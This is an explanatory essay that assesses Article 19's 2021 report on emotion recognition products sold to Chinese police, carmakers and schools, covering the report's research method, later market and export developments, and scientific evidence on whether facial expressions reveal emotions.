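# Emotional Entanglement: Article 19's 2021 report on emotion recognition in China

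## What is the report, and how was it researched?

Article 19's *Emotional Entanglement* (2021) studies Chinese companies that sell software they say can detect people's emotions. Shazeda Ahmed, then a doctoral candidate at UC Berkeley's School of Information, wrote it with Vidushi Marda, a lawyer and senior programme officer at Article 19. They examined 27 companies working in public security, driving and education, and called for a worldwide ban on the technology.

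Article 19 is a human rights organisation based in London, named after the article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights that protects freedom of expression. It divides its work into the "freedom to speak", which is the right to express opinions and question those in power, and the "freedom to know", which is the right to demand information from them. In the organisation's view, emotion recognition affects both. People may change their expressions if they know a camera is analysing their faces, and Ahmed and Marda found little evidence of public consultation or oversight in China.

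Emotional Entanglement has five aims: to examine the science behind emotion recognition products, to demonstrate that the products are incompatible with human rights standards, to describe who makes and uses them and why, to analyse the law that applies, and to recommend a response. Because Ahmed and Marda set out to show that the products are incompatible with those standards, rather than to ask whether they are, the report is advocacy as well as research. Article 19 also offers it on its website as a factual foundation for researchers, journalists and policymakers to build on, and readers can assess those facts without accepting the campaign.

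### What "emotion recognition" means

The glossary defines emotion recognition as a biometric application, meaning one that uses measurements of the body or behaviour. It uses machine learning (programs that improve at a task by training on large amounts of data) "in an attempt to identify individuals' emotional states" and sort them into categories such as anger, fear or happiness. The input may be a face, body movements, tone of voice, spoken or typed words, or signals such as heart rate and breathing. Facial recognition, by contrast, picks one person out of many or confirms that a person is who they claim to be.

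Article 19 describes a classroom system from Hikvision, the world's biggest maker of surveillance cameras, that both identifies pupils and classifies their emotions. Three cameras at the front of the room take attendance by matching pupils' faces to their identities. They also scan the faces every 30 seconds, and the software classifies each expression as fear, happiness, disgust, sadness, surprise, anger or neutral. A teacher can correct a wrong attendance record by looking at the empty chair, but has no comparable way to check whether a pupil marked as sad is sad. The teacher can ask her, but her answer is one more piece of evidence about her feelings, and psychologists dispute how much her face adds to it.

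Products sold in China as "emotion recognition" often include functions that fall outside the definition. The Hikvision system also logs six behaviours that are not emotions, including reading, raising a hand and laying one's head on the desk. Ahmed and Marda note that Chinese carmakers tend to use the same label for detecting tired drivers. Some of these functions, such as spotting closed eyes, require no theory of feelings. Evidence that such a product is in use, or that part of it works, therefore does not show that it successfully reads emotions.

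*Emotional Entanglement* focuses on systems that analyse the face, alone or in combination with other signals, because Article 19's research suggested that these were the most likely to be used in high-stakes settings. It mostly leaves out products that analyse only the voice.

### Why China, and why so early

Ahmed and Marda chose China partly because it was a large market. The country had skilled engineers, plentiful capital, willing customers and a state with political reasons to buy, so a new surveillance product could spread quickly there. The two figures they cite for the size of the business are forecasts, not records of sales. One, from a market-research press release, is US$65 billion worldwide by 2024. The other, from a Chinese news article, is a potential of nearly 100 billion yuan (about US$14.6 billion) for systems that combine several signals.

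Exports were another reason. The telecommunications company Huawei had already sold policing platforms to cities abroad, and Hikvision had sold facial recognition cameras to both democracies and autocracies. Chinese facial recognition firms had grown and begun exporting so quickly that foreign policymakers were caught by surprise, and Article 19 wanted to keep that from happening again with emotion recognition.

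The authors' third concern was technical standards, the agreed specifications that let equipment from different makers work together. Chinese firms were actively proposing standards for facial recognition at the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications. Ahmed and Marda feared that if these firms did the same for emotion recognition, doubtful assumptions about faces and feelings could be built into products worldwide.

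*Emotional Entanglement*'s own findings weaken its argument about exports. None of the companies studied seemed to have immediate plans to sell abroad. One, Alpha Hawkeye, had reportedly supplied its technology to countries along China's overseas infrastructure routes and attracted interest from security departments in five Southeast Asian countries, but Ahmed and Marda could find nothing further to support this. The argument therefore rests on an analogy with facial recognition and a plausible mechanism. In Asher-Schapiro's *China growing use of emotion recognition tech raises rights concerns* (2021), a news story for the Thomson Reuters Foundation, Marda explained that adding an emotion recognition service costs little once a city has cameras everywhere. Hikvision's equipment was by then in schools in Canada, Denmark, India and several other places, so a route for exports existed, but there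 was hardly any sign that it was being used.

Marda also told Asher-Schapiro that "this is not just a China problem", and the report cites examples from Europe, the United States, South Korea and elsewhere. However, it examines only China in depth and does not compare it with other countries.

Article 19 deliberately published the report while objections might still change the course of emotion recognition. Ahmed and Marda argue that campaigners against biometric technologies usually mobilise only once the technology is everywhere. They point to the 2020 controversy over facial recognition, when several large American companies backed away from selling it to varying degrees, with little effect on how much of it the public encountered. Studying emotion recognition early also meant that there were fewer installations to observe and fewer people who had lived with them, which shaped the kind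 of evidence Ahmed and Marda could collect.

### How the authors found 27 companies

Ahmed and Marda began by reviewing Mandarin-language papers in two Chinese academic databases, China National Knowledge Infrastructure and the Superstar Database. They searched for the Chinese terms for emotion recognition, micro-expression recognition (detecting very brief facial movements said to reveal hidden feelings) and affective computing, the research field these products come from.

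The researchers also consulted Tianyancha, a directory of Chinese technology companies, which tagged 19 firms as working on emotion recognition. They kept the eight whose products fitted public security, driving or education. Academic and news articles that mentioned those eight led them to 19 more firms, bringing the total to 27.

They then used Google, the Chinese search engine Baidu and the messaging and publishing platform WeChat to search for news in Mandarin about all these companies, and about start-ups and projects found in the academic papers. A research assistant looked for comparable cases in English. Two tables set out the results for ten public security firms and 11 education firms, which makes 20 different firms because Taigusys Computing appears in both. The driving companies appear only in the text.

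Article 19 gives two grounds for including a company: credible source material about it, both on and outside its own website, and named institutions that had tried or adopted its products. It relaxed these criteria when an older case seemed instructive. News coverage of Miaodong, a start-up in Guizhou province that sold interrogation software, dated from 2016, and Article 19 could not tell whether the company still existed. It kept Miaodong because the case showed how police might share interrogation footage with a developer. It also reasoned that competitors would probably replace any firms that had closed. That may well be right, but it leaves unclear how many of the 27 companies were in business in January 2021.

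### What this method can and cannot show

The method works best for documenting what vendors promise. A company's website is direct evidence of its sales pitch, and Ahmed and Marda read a large amount of material that English-language coverage had ignored. Because they also read the academic papers, they could trace an argument from a police college journal to a product brochure. This work is original and does not depend on whether the products work.

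The report has less evidence about actual use. Much of it comes from the companies or from articles that repeat what the companies said, and Ahmed and Marda are often candid about the gaps. Alpha Hawkeye, for example, reported trials at railway stations and airports without making clear whether these involved emotion recognition or only facial recognition. There is almost no evidence about how well the technology performs. Miaodong's accuracy reputedly rose from 50% to 80% after the police shared their videos, but the 80% figure comes from the company, and Ahmed and Marda cite no test to support it. Their account of the method mentions no interviews, site visits or trials of the software.

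The 27 firms are also not a representative sample of the market. The authors found most of them through articles about other firms on the list, which favours companies with good publicity. They also looked for companies with named customers, so the proportion of firms with customers in their sample can't be used to estimate the proportion in the industry. And because they chose the three fields in advance, we can't tell from the sample which uses were the most common. Ahmed told Asher-Schapiro that the companies they had documented "could be just the tip of the iceberg". That is a reasonable guess, but the method gives no way to estimate how many other companies there were.

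The report's most serious overstatement is about how the people being monitored feel. The executive summary states that people targeted by the technology in education "predominantly report feeling distrust, anxiety, and indifference". The body of the report refers only to "the few students interviewed", and the endnotes cite journalism: a 2019 article in the magazine The Disconnect, and 2018 pieces by Tencent News and the Los Angeles Times. Reporters spoke to a handful of pupils at a few schools, several of them at the same school in Hangzhou, which was already the subject of a public controversy. Their remarks are useful, but they aren't enough to establish what Chinese pupils predominantly feel.

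### Following purchases instead of marketing

Three months earlier, the online magazine ChinaFile had published *State of Surveillance* (2020), in which Jessica Batke and Mareike Ohlberg studied Chinese surveillance by a different method. They used the notices that Chinese government offices post when they want to buy something. Their dataset held 76,375 notices from June 2004 to May 2020. Each notice contained a term related to surveillance and named a purchaser responsible for monitoring the public, such as a local police authority. A narrower set of 22,061 notices recorded contracts that officials had awarded. ChinaFile chose this approach because working in China was difficult, and like Ahmed and Marda, it did no first-hand reporting there.

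Procurement notices have an advantage over brochures because buyers have less reason than sellers to exaggerate. They can also be counted over time. ChinaFile found the phrase "human face" in one awarded contract from 2009, about 350 from 2018 and 470 from 2019. *Emotional Entanglement* has no comparable yearly counts for emotion recognition, so it can show that a market existed but not how fast public bodies were buying.

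ChinaFile cautions that the notices show what officials order, which is an unreliable guide to what they install or how well they use it. The record is also incomplete, and the gaps are not random. Only 176 of the notices came from Xinjiang, though the authorities there were building one of the most intrusive surveillance systems in the country at the time. ChinaFile thinks officials probably deleted some notices after news reports about them.

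The notices are also poorly suited to Ahmed and Marda's question because the initial announcements seldom name technology companies. ChinaFile's *Cameras and Software* explains that contracts usually go to intermediaries, who buy the equipment and pass it on. A researcher who started from the notices would have struggled to find a small firm like EmoKit, which sells interrogation software, and would have missed almost all of schools' own purchases and cars sold to private drivers. It would be better to combine the two methods, at least for the police products, by taking company and product names from the marketing and then searching for them in the notices and their long annexes. Journalists have since made greater use of procurement records. *Four Takeaways From a Times Investigation Into China's Expanding Surveillance State* (Qian, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) draws on more than 100,000 government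 bidding documents.

### First reactions

Asher-Schapiro's story of 27 January 2021 was among the first press reports, and The Japan Times (2021) carried it the next day. He asked the computer maker Lenovo about the classroom products that Ahmed and Marda had attributed to it, and got no immediate reply. In February Global Government Forum's *Emotion recognition tech fundamentally flawed, says human rights charity* (2021) summarised the findings for civil servants, including the US$65 billion forecast. By March reporters were looking at individual vendors, and a Taipei Times (2021) article on Taigusys drew on Marda as an expert.

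Ahmed continued to speak about the research as a visiting researcher at the AI Now Institute, then based at New York University. In comments to the Guardian, she objected to the prospect of Chinese conceptions of race being built into technology and exported. In an interview posted by the institute, she said emotion recognition was used in Chinese shopping malls on hundreds and potentially thousands of people a day. The report's three fields did not include shops, so this gives some support to her remark about the iceberg.

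The Chinese response came from the state-run newspaper Global Times. Its article *China leads in emotion recognition tech, reinforces privacy rules to tackle abuse*, published on 3 March 2021, called the report slander and its human rights claims baseless, on the grounds that many other countries also use the technology. The article did not dispute the report's description of the market, and it interviewed the heads of EmoKit and CM Cross, two of the 27 companies, both evidently still in business. It also listed the interrogation of criminal suspects among the technology's uses. Global Times had a strong motive to deny this, which makes the admission more credible. Wei Qingchen of EmoKit put the accuracy of such systems at 70 to 95%, but this is again a vendor's own figure and not independent evidence.

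## What did it find in police work, cars and schools, and what has changed?

Article 19 found companies selling emotion recognition to Chinese police for three purposes. The first is early warning, in which cameras scan people passing through a station or border post to flag possible threats before the police know of any offence. The second is closer monitoring of people who have already attracted attention. The third is interrogation, where the software analyses video of a suspect's face, movements and voice. Some vendors market this use as a more scientific successor to the polygraph.

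Police uses of emotion recognition depend on a belief that people feel guilty before they commit a crime and can't hide it in their facial expressions. A researcher at the Hubei Police Academy proposed filming criminals before and after their crimes, so that software could learn their facial movements and look for them in people with no record. Two researchers at Sichuan Police College imagined an inspection system for the Tibetan border that would identify "Tibetan independence elements" by their micro-expressions. They thought it would be fairer than ordinary checks because it would delay fewer travellers. These were only proposals, but vendors use the same reasoning in their marketing. CM Cross's interrogation software converts its readings into a "tension index" with results such as "normal" and "additional inspection suggested", so officers also get a recommendation about whether to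 investigate further.

The most concrete result from a named site comes from Yiwu railway station in Zhejiang province. According to a local news story, authorities used Alpha Hawkeye's system to catch 153 "criminals" there between October 2014 and October 2015, or about three a week. The offence in the headline was possession of two different identity cards, which is much less serious than terrorism. Ahmed and Marda give no figure for travellers whom the system flagged and officers then let go, so we can't tell how often it was right. Officers who check enough people's papers at a busy station will find some offenders, however they choose whom to stop.

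In November 2019 Li Xiaoyu, a policing expert from the public security bureau in Altay, Xinjiang, told the Financial Times that emotion recognition could quickly identify suspects and that "we've already started using it", according to Biometric Update's *Face biometrics privacy lawsuit goes ahead in China*. A Baidu representative told the same newspaper that only a few public security bureaus and schools had it. Wakefield later reported for the BBC, in *AI emotion-detection software tested on Uyghurs*, that a Chinese software company had tried its product on members of Xinjiang's Uyghur minority. These accounts suggest real but limited use, some of it on people with very little power to object.

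### The exchange of data between police and vendors

Companies need recordings of people under real pressure to train this kind of software. The police have plenty of these recordings, which are expensive to get elsewhere. According to an article about the Nanjing company Xinktech, cited in *Emotional Entanglement*, training a model takes at least 10,000 samples costing 2,000 to 3,000 yuan each. That comes to 20 to 30 million yuan, at least twice the value of the military contract that EmoKit reported as one of its big successes.

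Police officers helped Xinktech label more than 2,000 hours of video. Its chief executive, Ling Zhihui, explained the attraction of this market: "the government has pain points, funding, and data". The police got training and early access to the software. A Xinktech manager taught on a course for interrogators from across Jiangsu province, and a district police bureau in Wuhan piloted one of the company's systems. Xinktech reportedly sold its interrogation platform, Lingshi, to police and prosecutors in seven provinces and regions, including Xinjiang.

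Miaodong's claimed rise in accuracy from 50% to 80% came from a similar arrangement. In 2016 officials in a high-tech zone in Guiyang noticed the start-up, and it teamed up with the public security bureau in Liupanshui, which gave it several archived interrogation videos. If the software was meant to tell lies from truth, 50% is no better than tossing a coin, and several videos seem a thin basis for so large an improvement.

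EmoKit reportedly obtained 20 terabytes of interrogation video from a police department in southern China. The suspects in the footage had little power to refuse. In late 2019 the company's chief executive described a pilot in which police in Qujing, Yunnan province, would try its interrogation software. EmoKit planned to include the results in an application to become an approved supplier to the Ministry of Public Security, so it had a strong interest in the outcome. Ahmed and Marda report no results from the pilot.

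The exchange has continued in other branches of police technology. *China's security state sells an AI dream*, Wang's 2025 report for the New York Times, describes a Beijing conference where companies pitched AI to police officers. A representative of the speech recognition company iFlytek said there that police reports were especially useful to it because of their volume. Wang also cites an analysis published by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, which found that Chinese facial recognition companies with public security contracts went on to develop more new commercial products than companies that did not work with the police. Police data may therefore be worth more to a small vendor than the fee.

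### Prisons and the police expos

Two months after *Emotional Entanglement* came out, the Guardian interviewed Chen Wei, the founder of Taigusys, in an article that the Taipei Times reprinted. According to the article, Taigusys systems were in about 300 prisons, detention centres and remand facilities, with 60,000 cameras between them. If all of those cameras read emotions, this would be by far the largest deployment on record, but there are reasons to doubt that they do. The company's best seller at the time was a doorway system that displayed visitors' body temperature and estimated their age. Business Chief's *Chinese Firm Taigusys Launches Emotion-Recognition System* lists Huawei, China Mobile and PetroChina among the company's clients but notes that none had revealed whether it had bought the emotion software. In the same month, Ma Ai, who directs a criminal psychology centre at a Beijing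 university, told Global Times that his own system was in five or six prisons. It measures heart rate, eye movement and other signs while a prisoner looks at a camera for three or four seconds. The two figures could both be true because they describe different products, but Ma's is more believable.

Chen said the cameras helped prevent violence and suicide. He also said they made prisoners more docile, because people who know what the system does "won't consciously try to violate certain rules". This effect depends on prisoners believing that the system works, so it would be just as strong if the readings were wrong. Alison Sile Chen-Zhao, who studies AI and surveillance at the University of California San Diego, made the same point to Wang about Chinese surveillance in general.

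Companies were still marketing monitoring technology for detention in May 2024. Dang's *AI-enabled ‘covert’ detention monitoring cameras, drone disrupters headline China police gear fair* reports that a Beijing police fair that month featured a system that monitored detainees' vital signs, facial expressions and risk of suicide. The June 2026 fair featured similar technology. South China Morning Post's *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* (2026) describes a camera from the surveillance company Tiandy that measures the heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen of up to six people in about ten seconds. Tiandy claims an accuracy of over 90% and recommends the camera for interrogation waiting areas, where it can warn of a medical emergency. In that use, the camera measures physical health rather than emotion, and a doctor could check its blood pressure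 readings with a cuff.

Other exhibitors claimed much more. Lianxin Technology says in its brochure that it can assess a person's personality, emotional stability, "core motivations" and risk of committing a crime after they look at a camera for eight to 12 seconds. The company says that a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, does the psychological analysis and that more than 30 police stations use its products. It suggests that police use the results to help decide whether to detain someone. Anhui Wuyu Security Technology uses cameras to detect changes in blood beneath the skin of the face, and claims to assess a person's emotional state, character and integrity from these changes. According to its website, police, border and anti-corruption agencies in more than 20 provinces and cities use its products, and employers from the military to kindergartens have screened job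 applicants with them.

At least eight of the ten police vendors in *Emotional Entanglement* already used heart rate, blood flow or other physiological data, so this is not a move from facial expressions to the body. The language model is new, and vendors now claim to infer more. In 2018 Xinktech offered to detect eight emotions, while Lianxin now offers to estimate whether someone will commit a crime.

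### Cars, insurance and credit

Most of the products for drivers are much milder. When the software in a Great Wall Motors VV7 classified a reporter as angry, it played more up-tempo music. Chang'an's UNI-T responds to frequent yawning and blinking by telling the driver to be more alert or by playing "rejuvenating" music. An error in either car would lead only to unwanted music or a needless warning.

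Mistakes could do more harm at Ping An, China's biggest insurance group. At a 2019 expo, it demonstrated a system that uses drivers' micro-expressions to predict how risky their driving will be, combined with another that detects dozing, smoking and phone use. Its chief scientist praised the technology for speeding up the investigation of claims. A driver can ignore a dashboard warning, but he can't ignore an insurer that has a record of his apparent mood before a crash. Ahmed and Marda see a shift from preventing accidents to assessing customers. However, their evidence is a demonstration, and they name no driver whose premium or claim the system affected.

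Their claim about credit is weaker still. In the executive summary they write that private companies use emotion recognition to "determine people's access to credit", and Global Government Forum repeated this in its news story. The body of the study contains little support for it. A table gives "loan interviews at banks" as a suggested use of EmoKit's products, and the title of an article in the endnotes mentions anti-fraud services that EmoKit provided to online lenders. A lender that screens applicants for fraud may well turn some down, so the claim is not absurd, but Ahmed and Marda identify no bank or lender that refused anyone a loan because of an emotion reading.

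### Hangzhou No. 11 Middle School

The best-documented case in the study comes from a school. In May 2018, Hangzhou No. 11 Middle School, which teaches pupils of high-school age despite its name, unveiled a Smart Classroom Behaviour Management System it had developed with Hikvision. The city's educational technology centre, which handles purchasing and technical training for Hangzhou's schools, organised the launch, so local government was involved from the beginning.

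The system scanned pupils' faces every 30 seconds and gave each pupil an A, B or C based on their expressions and behaviour, which appeared on a screen near the teacher's desk. According to the school, the only behaviour that counted as negative was resting one's head on the desk, and a pupil who did it often enough got a C. Twenty minutes into each lesson, the screen showed the teacher which pupils were inattentive, and the notice disappeared after three minutes. Monitors in the corridors showed how many pupils were making neutral or "sour" faces.

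The school said it had tested the system on only two tenth-grade classes. Some pupils were frightened when their teachers demonstrated it, and several worried that the school would penalise them if the cameras recorded them as unfocused. One said that since the cameras arrived, "I haven't dared to be absent-minded in class". Another pupil was less concerned, saying, "We don't look at this thing too often." Pupils noticed that the system sometimes gave attentive classmates a C, and some found they could get it to rate them as concentrating by staring straight ahead. A teacher admitted to glancing at the screen during lessons but had not criticised anyone for appearing on it.

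Vice Principal Zhang Guanchao was more positive. He told the news site ThePaper that pupils were adapting their behaviour and teachers were using the data to change how they taught. The pupils' remarks partly support this, although adapting may only mean learning to stare at the front. ThePaper's article suggested also using the data to compare teachers' popularity by counting the happy faces in their classes. Ni Mijing, a Shanghai education official on a panel of experts that the school convened, warned against this. He thought that judging teachers with such technology would distort the data, presumably because teachers would start teaching for the cameras.

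When critics raised privacy concerns, Principal Ni Ziyuan replied that the system kept only the behavioural information it extracted, not the video. Zhang added that the data stayed on the school's servers, that only certain staff could see it, and that the software analysed groups, not individuals. The last claim is hard to reconcile with a screen that told teachers which pupils weren't paying attention, and storing data locally doesn't help a pupil whose main worry is the teacher. The school also promised that the data would not affect academic evaluations, but when the Beijing News asked Zhang about extending the system to evaluations, he said he couldn't discuss it yet.

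Accounts conflict on how the experiment ended. The Financial Times reported in July 2018 that the school had stopped using the system in the same month it was launched. In spring 2019 Zhang said that the school had modified the system so that it no longer assessed expressions but still detected heads on desks and issued behavioural scores. According to other reports, the system was removed altogether. The school may have switched it off during the controversy and later brought back a reduced version, which would reconcile the first two accounts, but Ahmed and Marda could not confirm what happened. In every account, the emotion recognition had ended within about a year.

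The school's canteen is Ahmed and Marda's clearest example of function creep, the use of a system or its data beyond its original purpose. In 2017 the school introduced facial recognition so that pupils could pay for lunch with their faces. It soon used the same technology to monitor library loans and to compile a yearly nutrition report on each pupil, which told parents what their child had eaten. None of this involved reading emotions. But once the cameras and the database of faces exist, each new use is easy to add and seems like a small step. Zhang proposed another such step, suggesting that the school nurse could give the classroom system a list of sick pupils so that it would stop marking them as inattentive. This would have fixed an error in the software by giving it medical information.

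### Classrooms after Hangzhou

The controversy did not stop other vendors. Hanwang Education had supplied at least seven schools with its classroom cameras by December 2017, and New Oriental had put its "AI Dual Teacher" system, which it said could detect emotions, in more than 600 classrooms in 30 cities. Lenovo sold education technology in more than a dozen provinces, but its emotion recognition was an optional module, so outsiders could not tell how many schools used it. Pupils at a middle school in Inner Mongolia unplugged Hanwang's cameras the day before their final exams.

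In July 2021 the Chinese government barred companies from making a profit by tutoring schoolchildren in core subjects. TAL, New Oriental and VIPKID, three of the 11 education firms in Article 19's study, lost much of their business and a large part of the market for their attention-tracking tools. The ban targeted private tutoring, so companies such as Hikvision could keep selling cameras to ordinary schools.

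It has also become harder to tell which companies sell emotion recognition. According to a blog post that Ahmed and Marda cite, some education companies dropped phrases such as "emotion recognition" and "magic mirror" from their marketing because parents disliked the monitoring. If so, a search for those phrases will miss products that still do the same thing, and fewer results would not prove that schools had lost interest.

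### The market and exports since 2021

EmoKit, CM Cross and Taigusys were all in business in March 2021, but it is unclear whether they still are. Press reports from the 2026 police expos mention none of the ten police vendors that Ahmed and Marda listed, but this is weak evidence that they have closed. More than 100 companies exhibited at a September expo in Lianyungang (Zhao, 2026, *Robotic dog plays officer*), and reporters named only a few of them. The big hardware companies are still active, and both Hikvision and Huawei attended the conference that Wang described.

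Forecasts are a poor guide to how much the market has grown. The prediction of US$65 billion worldwide by 2024 started from US$5 billion in 2015. The Guardian's article on Taigusys gave nearly US$36 billion for 2023, with growth of almost 30% a year, which would make about US$47 billion in 2024. Police budgets are more informative. China's spending on public security IT rose from 10.8 billion yuan in 2015 to 25.5 billion in 2025, according to China Daily figures quoted in *How to catch a baddie* (Tay, 2026). Ahmed and Marda cite a potential market of nearly 100 billion yuan for multimodal emotion recognition, about four times the 2025 budget for all public security IT. Carmakers, schools and hospitals would also be customers, but they would have to buy a great deal to make up the difference.

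Ahmed and Marda had found almost no exports as of January 2021, but evidence of some appeared soon after. According to the Taipei Times reprint of the Taigusys interview, security services in Thailand and some African countries used the same Taigusys system as Chinese police. The article names no agency and gives no date or number of cameras, but it suggests that at least one of the 27 companies was already selling abroad.

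Since then China has promoted its police technology to foreign buyers much more openly. A research institute of the Ministry of Public Security hosted the Lianyungang expo, which had a section on equipment exports and drew delegates from Zimbabwe, Uzbekistan and Burkina Faso. Zhao describes an exhibitor showing a police sergeant from Seychelles an AI system for interrogations. The system transcribes speech and picks out keywords, but she doesn't mention it reading emotions. Tay reports that Nexwise exports to more than 20 countries, but its best-known product is a robot dog that fires nets. AI lie detection was also on display there. Indonesia expressed interest in Chinese equipment at the June expo in Beijing, mainly for counterterrorism. A foreign police force that wants emotion recognition can therefore find Chinese sellers more easily than in 2021, but the Taigusys interview remains the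 clearest report that any has bought it.

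## Can these systems tell what a person feels?

Article 19 argues that sellers of emotion recognition rely on three assumptions: that facial expressions are universal, that they reveal a person's inner state, and that software can read them reliably enough for decisions. It says scientists have discredited all three for decades. Each assumption needs to be assessed separately, because evidence against one may not refute the others. For example, even if angry people everywhere scowled, software could mistake concentration for anger, because people also scowl when they concentrate.

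### Basic Emotion Theory and micro-expressions

Most of the categories in these products go back to the American psychologist Paul Ekman. From the 1960s he showed photographs of posed faces to people in many countries, including the Fore of Papua New Guinea, who had little contact with the West. They largely agreed on which faces showed anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Ekman concluded that each of these emotions has its own expression, common to all cultures, a view known as Basic Emotion Theory. Its supporters think each emotion has a typical expression, but accept that people may vary or suppress it to suit the manners of their culture.

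Ekman and his colleague Wallace Friesen also argued that suppressed feelings leak out in micro-expressions. Someone hiding fear, for instance, may show it for a fraction of a second before regaining control. The police researchers who hoped to spot criminals and separatists by their faces relied on this idea.

The evidence for micro-expressions as a detection tool is poor. Article 19 cites research that found them too brief and too infrequent to be reliable. Wright (2020), in *Suspect AI*, describes a related programme at American airports, on which the Transportation Security Administration spent $900 million. It drew on some of Ekman's techniques to detect suspicious behaviour, and two government bodies judged it ineffective in 2013. The programme relied on human officers, so it did not test software. But better cameras would solve only part of the problem, because a traveller who hides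 his fear may be afraid of flying or of the police.

### How often people make the expected face

The most important scientific source in *Emotional Entanglement* is *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a 2019 review by Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues that Article 19 says covers evidence from 1,000 papers. Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist at Northeastern University, is a leading critic of Basic Emotion Theory and has proposed a rival theory.

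The review examines whether expressions are reliable and specific signs of emotion. A scowl is a reliable sign of anger if angry people usually scowl, and a specific one if people who aren't angry seldom do. Specificity matters at least as much as reliability for a camera-based system, because the system has to infer the feeling from the expression.

In a typical experiment, researchers show people a film clip or photograph meant to provoke an emotion and ask them what they felt. Trained coders then record which facial muscles moved. Barrett and colleagues draw on an analysis that pooled 76 such studies, with 4,487 participants. On average, people made the predicted face in only 22% of emotional episodes, and the figure for individual emotions ranged from 11% to 35%. Barrett and colleagues count 20% to 40% as weak evidence and anything lower as no support.

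We know even less about specificity, because most studies don't report how often people make the face without having the feeling. People who aren't happy can deliberately produce a smile that wrinkles the corners of the eyes, though psychologists have long treated it as the mark of real happiness. In one study of judo fighters who had just won a match, only eight of 55 smiled this way, all while interacting with other people.

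Northeastern University's *You can't determine emotion from someone's facial movements* describes a study in which Barrett and other researchers used machine learning to analyse actors' portrayals of emotions. Although an actor's job is to make feelings visible, the actors showed the same emotion with many different facial expressions and used similar expressions for different emotions.

### The same numbers, read two ways

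Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, found similarly low rates. People showed the complete predicted expression about 13% of the time when they felt the emotion, or 23% if partial expressions counted. The correlation between the strength of the feeling and the strength of the expression was .30, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The researchers concluded that the six emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted expressions. They also produced the pooled analysis behind Barrett's 22%, so their paper updates that figure rather than independently confirming it.

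A published reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), draws the opposite conclusion from the same data. It points out that the link is about 1.5 times as large as the average effect in social psychology. It also argues that Durán and Fernández-Dols understated the link by leaving out some relevant studies, such as those on amusement.

Both sides can be right, because they are answering different questions. A correlation of .30 is good evidence that feelings affect facial expressions, which supports the reply's hypothesis. But differences in feeling then account for only about 9% of the differences in expression. That is far too little for judging one pupil or one suspect, so the reply doesn't show that the products work.

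Much larger studies have had similar results. Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024), in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, recorded 45,231 reactions to 2,185 short videos. The participants, mostly from North America, Europe and Japan, chose from 34 emotions to report what they felt. When the researchers averaged the reactions to each video, faces predicted the reported feelings well, with correlations of .70 in the United States and .80 in Japan. Predictions from one person's face were only modestly accurate.

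This is the best evidence in favour of the technology, and it would help a film studio that wants to know whether a scene makes audiences sad, but police officers and teachers want to know what an individual feels. Cowen's team had also told participants to use their faces expressively, after people in a pilot said they had been holding back. Suspects are unlikely to make their feelings so easy to read. Several of the researchers, including Cowen, worked for Hume AI, which develops emotion-reading software, so they had a commercial interest in a positive result. That makes their candour about individuals more convincing.

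### Do expressions mean the same thing everywhere?

Article 19 has most to concede on universality, the claim that facial expressions mean the same thing across cultures. *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* (Brooks, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of 5,833 people in China, Ethiopia, India, South Africa, the United States and Venezuela. Participants copied facial expressions from photographs and said what emotions the expressions conveyed. The researchers trained a neural network on the copies, so that the age, sex or race of the person in the original photograph could not influence the result. They found 28 distinct kinds of expression, 21 of them with strong evidence of a shared meaning in all six countries. This team also included Hume AI staff, but the study is far larger than the early ones that Ekman's critics attack.

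However, all the participants had webcams and internet access, and may have learned some of these meanings from the same films and websites. Researchers have found less agreement in remote societies. Barrett and colleagues report that Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea consistently read the wide-eyed, gasping "fear" face as a threat. Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania were more likely to choose the expected faces if they had been to school or spoke Swahili than if they had little contact with outsiders.

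Many of the classic experiments inflated agreement by asking people to match faces to a short list of emotions. Someone who thinks a scowling man looks puzzled can't say so if "puzzled" isn't on the list. When researchers let the Hadza use their own words, 65% called the scowling face angry, but they often used the same word for the frowning, nose-wrinkling and gasping faces.

According to *Data-driven psychophysical methods to diversify SIAs and address bias* (2026), people in East Asian cultures are often significantly worse than Westerners at recognising the standard facial expressions of fear, surprise, anger and disgust. The most likely reason is that these expressions are partly Western. Software built around them could therefore be less suitable for China than for the West.

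Many facial expressions probably have similar meanings across much of the modern world, but not everywhere. This doesn't help the vendors much, because observers may all agree that a man looks angry when he is only squinting because he is short-sighted. Brooks's team say they studied what faces convey to observers, not which movements prove an underlying feeling.

### What "accuracy" measures

The same distinction undermines most accuracy figures for emotion recognition. Developers train and test their software on images with labels such as "angry" or "happy". Latif, Ali and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Based Emotion Recognition*, note that in most datasets these labels come from annotators who looked at the pictures, not the people in them. Most systems also use laboratory recordings of actors pretending to have emotions. A program that scores 95% against annotators' labels is very good at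 predicting those labels, but the score doesn't measure how often the annotators were right about what people felt.

The problem is worse for police products. Officers labelled Xinktech's interrogation videos, so the software learned to reproduce their judgments of suspects. If the officers tended to mistake nervousness for guilt, a program that matched their labels well would make the same mistake faster and appear objective. Miaodong's claimed 80% accuracy has a similar problem, because we don't know how anyone determined the right answers.

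Better AI will not fix this by itself. Reading a face means detecting which muscles moved, then inferring what the movement means. In a 2017 competition that Barrett and colleagues describe, 38 programs tried to detect facial movements in everyday photographs. Accuracy was below 83%, compared with over 90% in ideal laboratory conditions. AI has improved enormously since then, and models that combine images, sound and language may now do much better at both steps. But however capable a model is, testing it against annotators' labels can show only that it matches the annotators.

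A fairer test would compare the software's answers with what people say they felt, in the setting where customers will use it. Self-reports have flaws too, because people lie, forget or lack the words, and interrogators have particular reason to distrust them. But no bodily measurement can replace them, because none reliably identifies a specific emotion. Tcherkassof and Dupré (2020), in *The emotion–facial expression link*, observe that developers of several tools have taken for granted a link between feelings and faces that scientists still debate.

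### Heart rate, blood flow and head movements

The scientific case in *Emotional Entanglement* is weakest for police systems. Its discussion of reliability deals with faces, but its own table shows that most police vendors also measure the body. Several say they can detect pulse or facial blood flow on video, which is plausible because each heartbeat slightly changes the colour of the skin. Studies of facial expressions can't show whether these readings reveal emotions.

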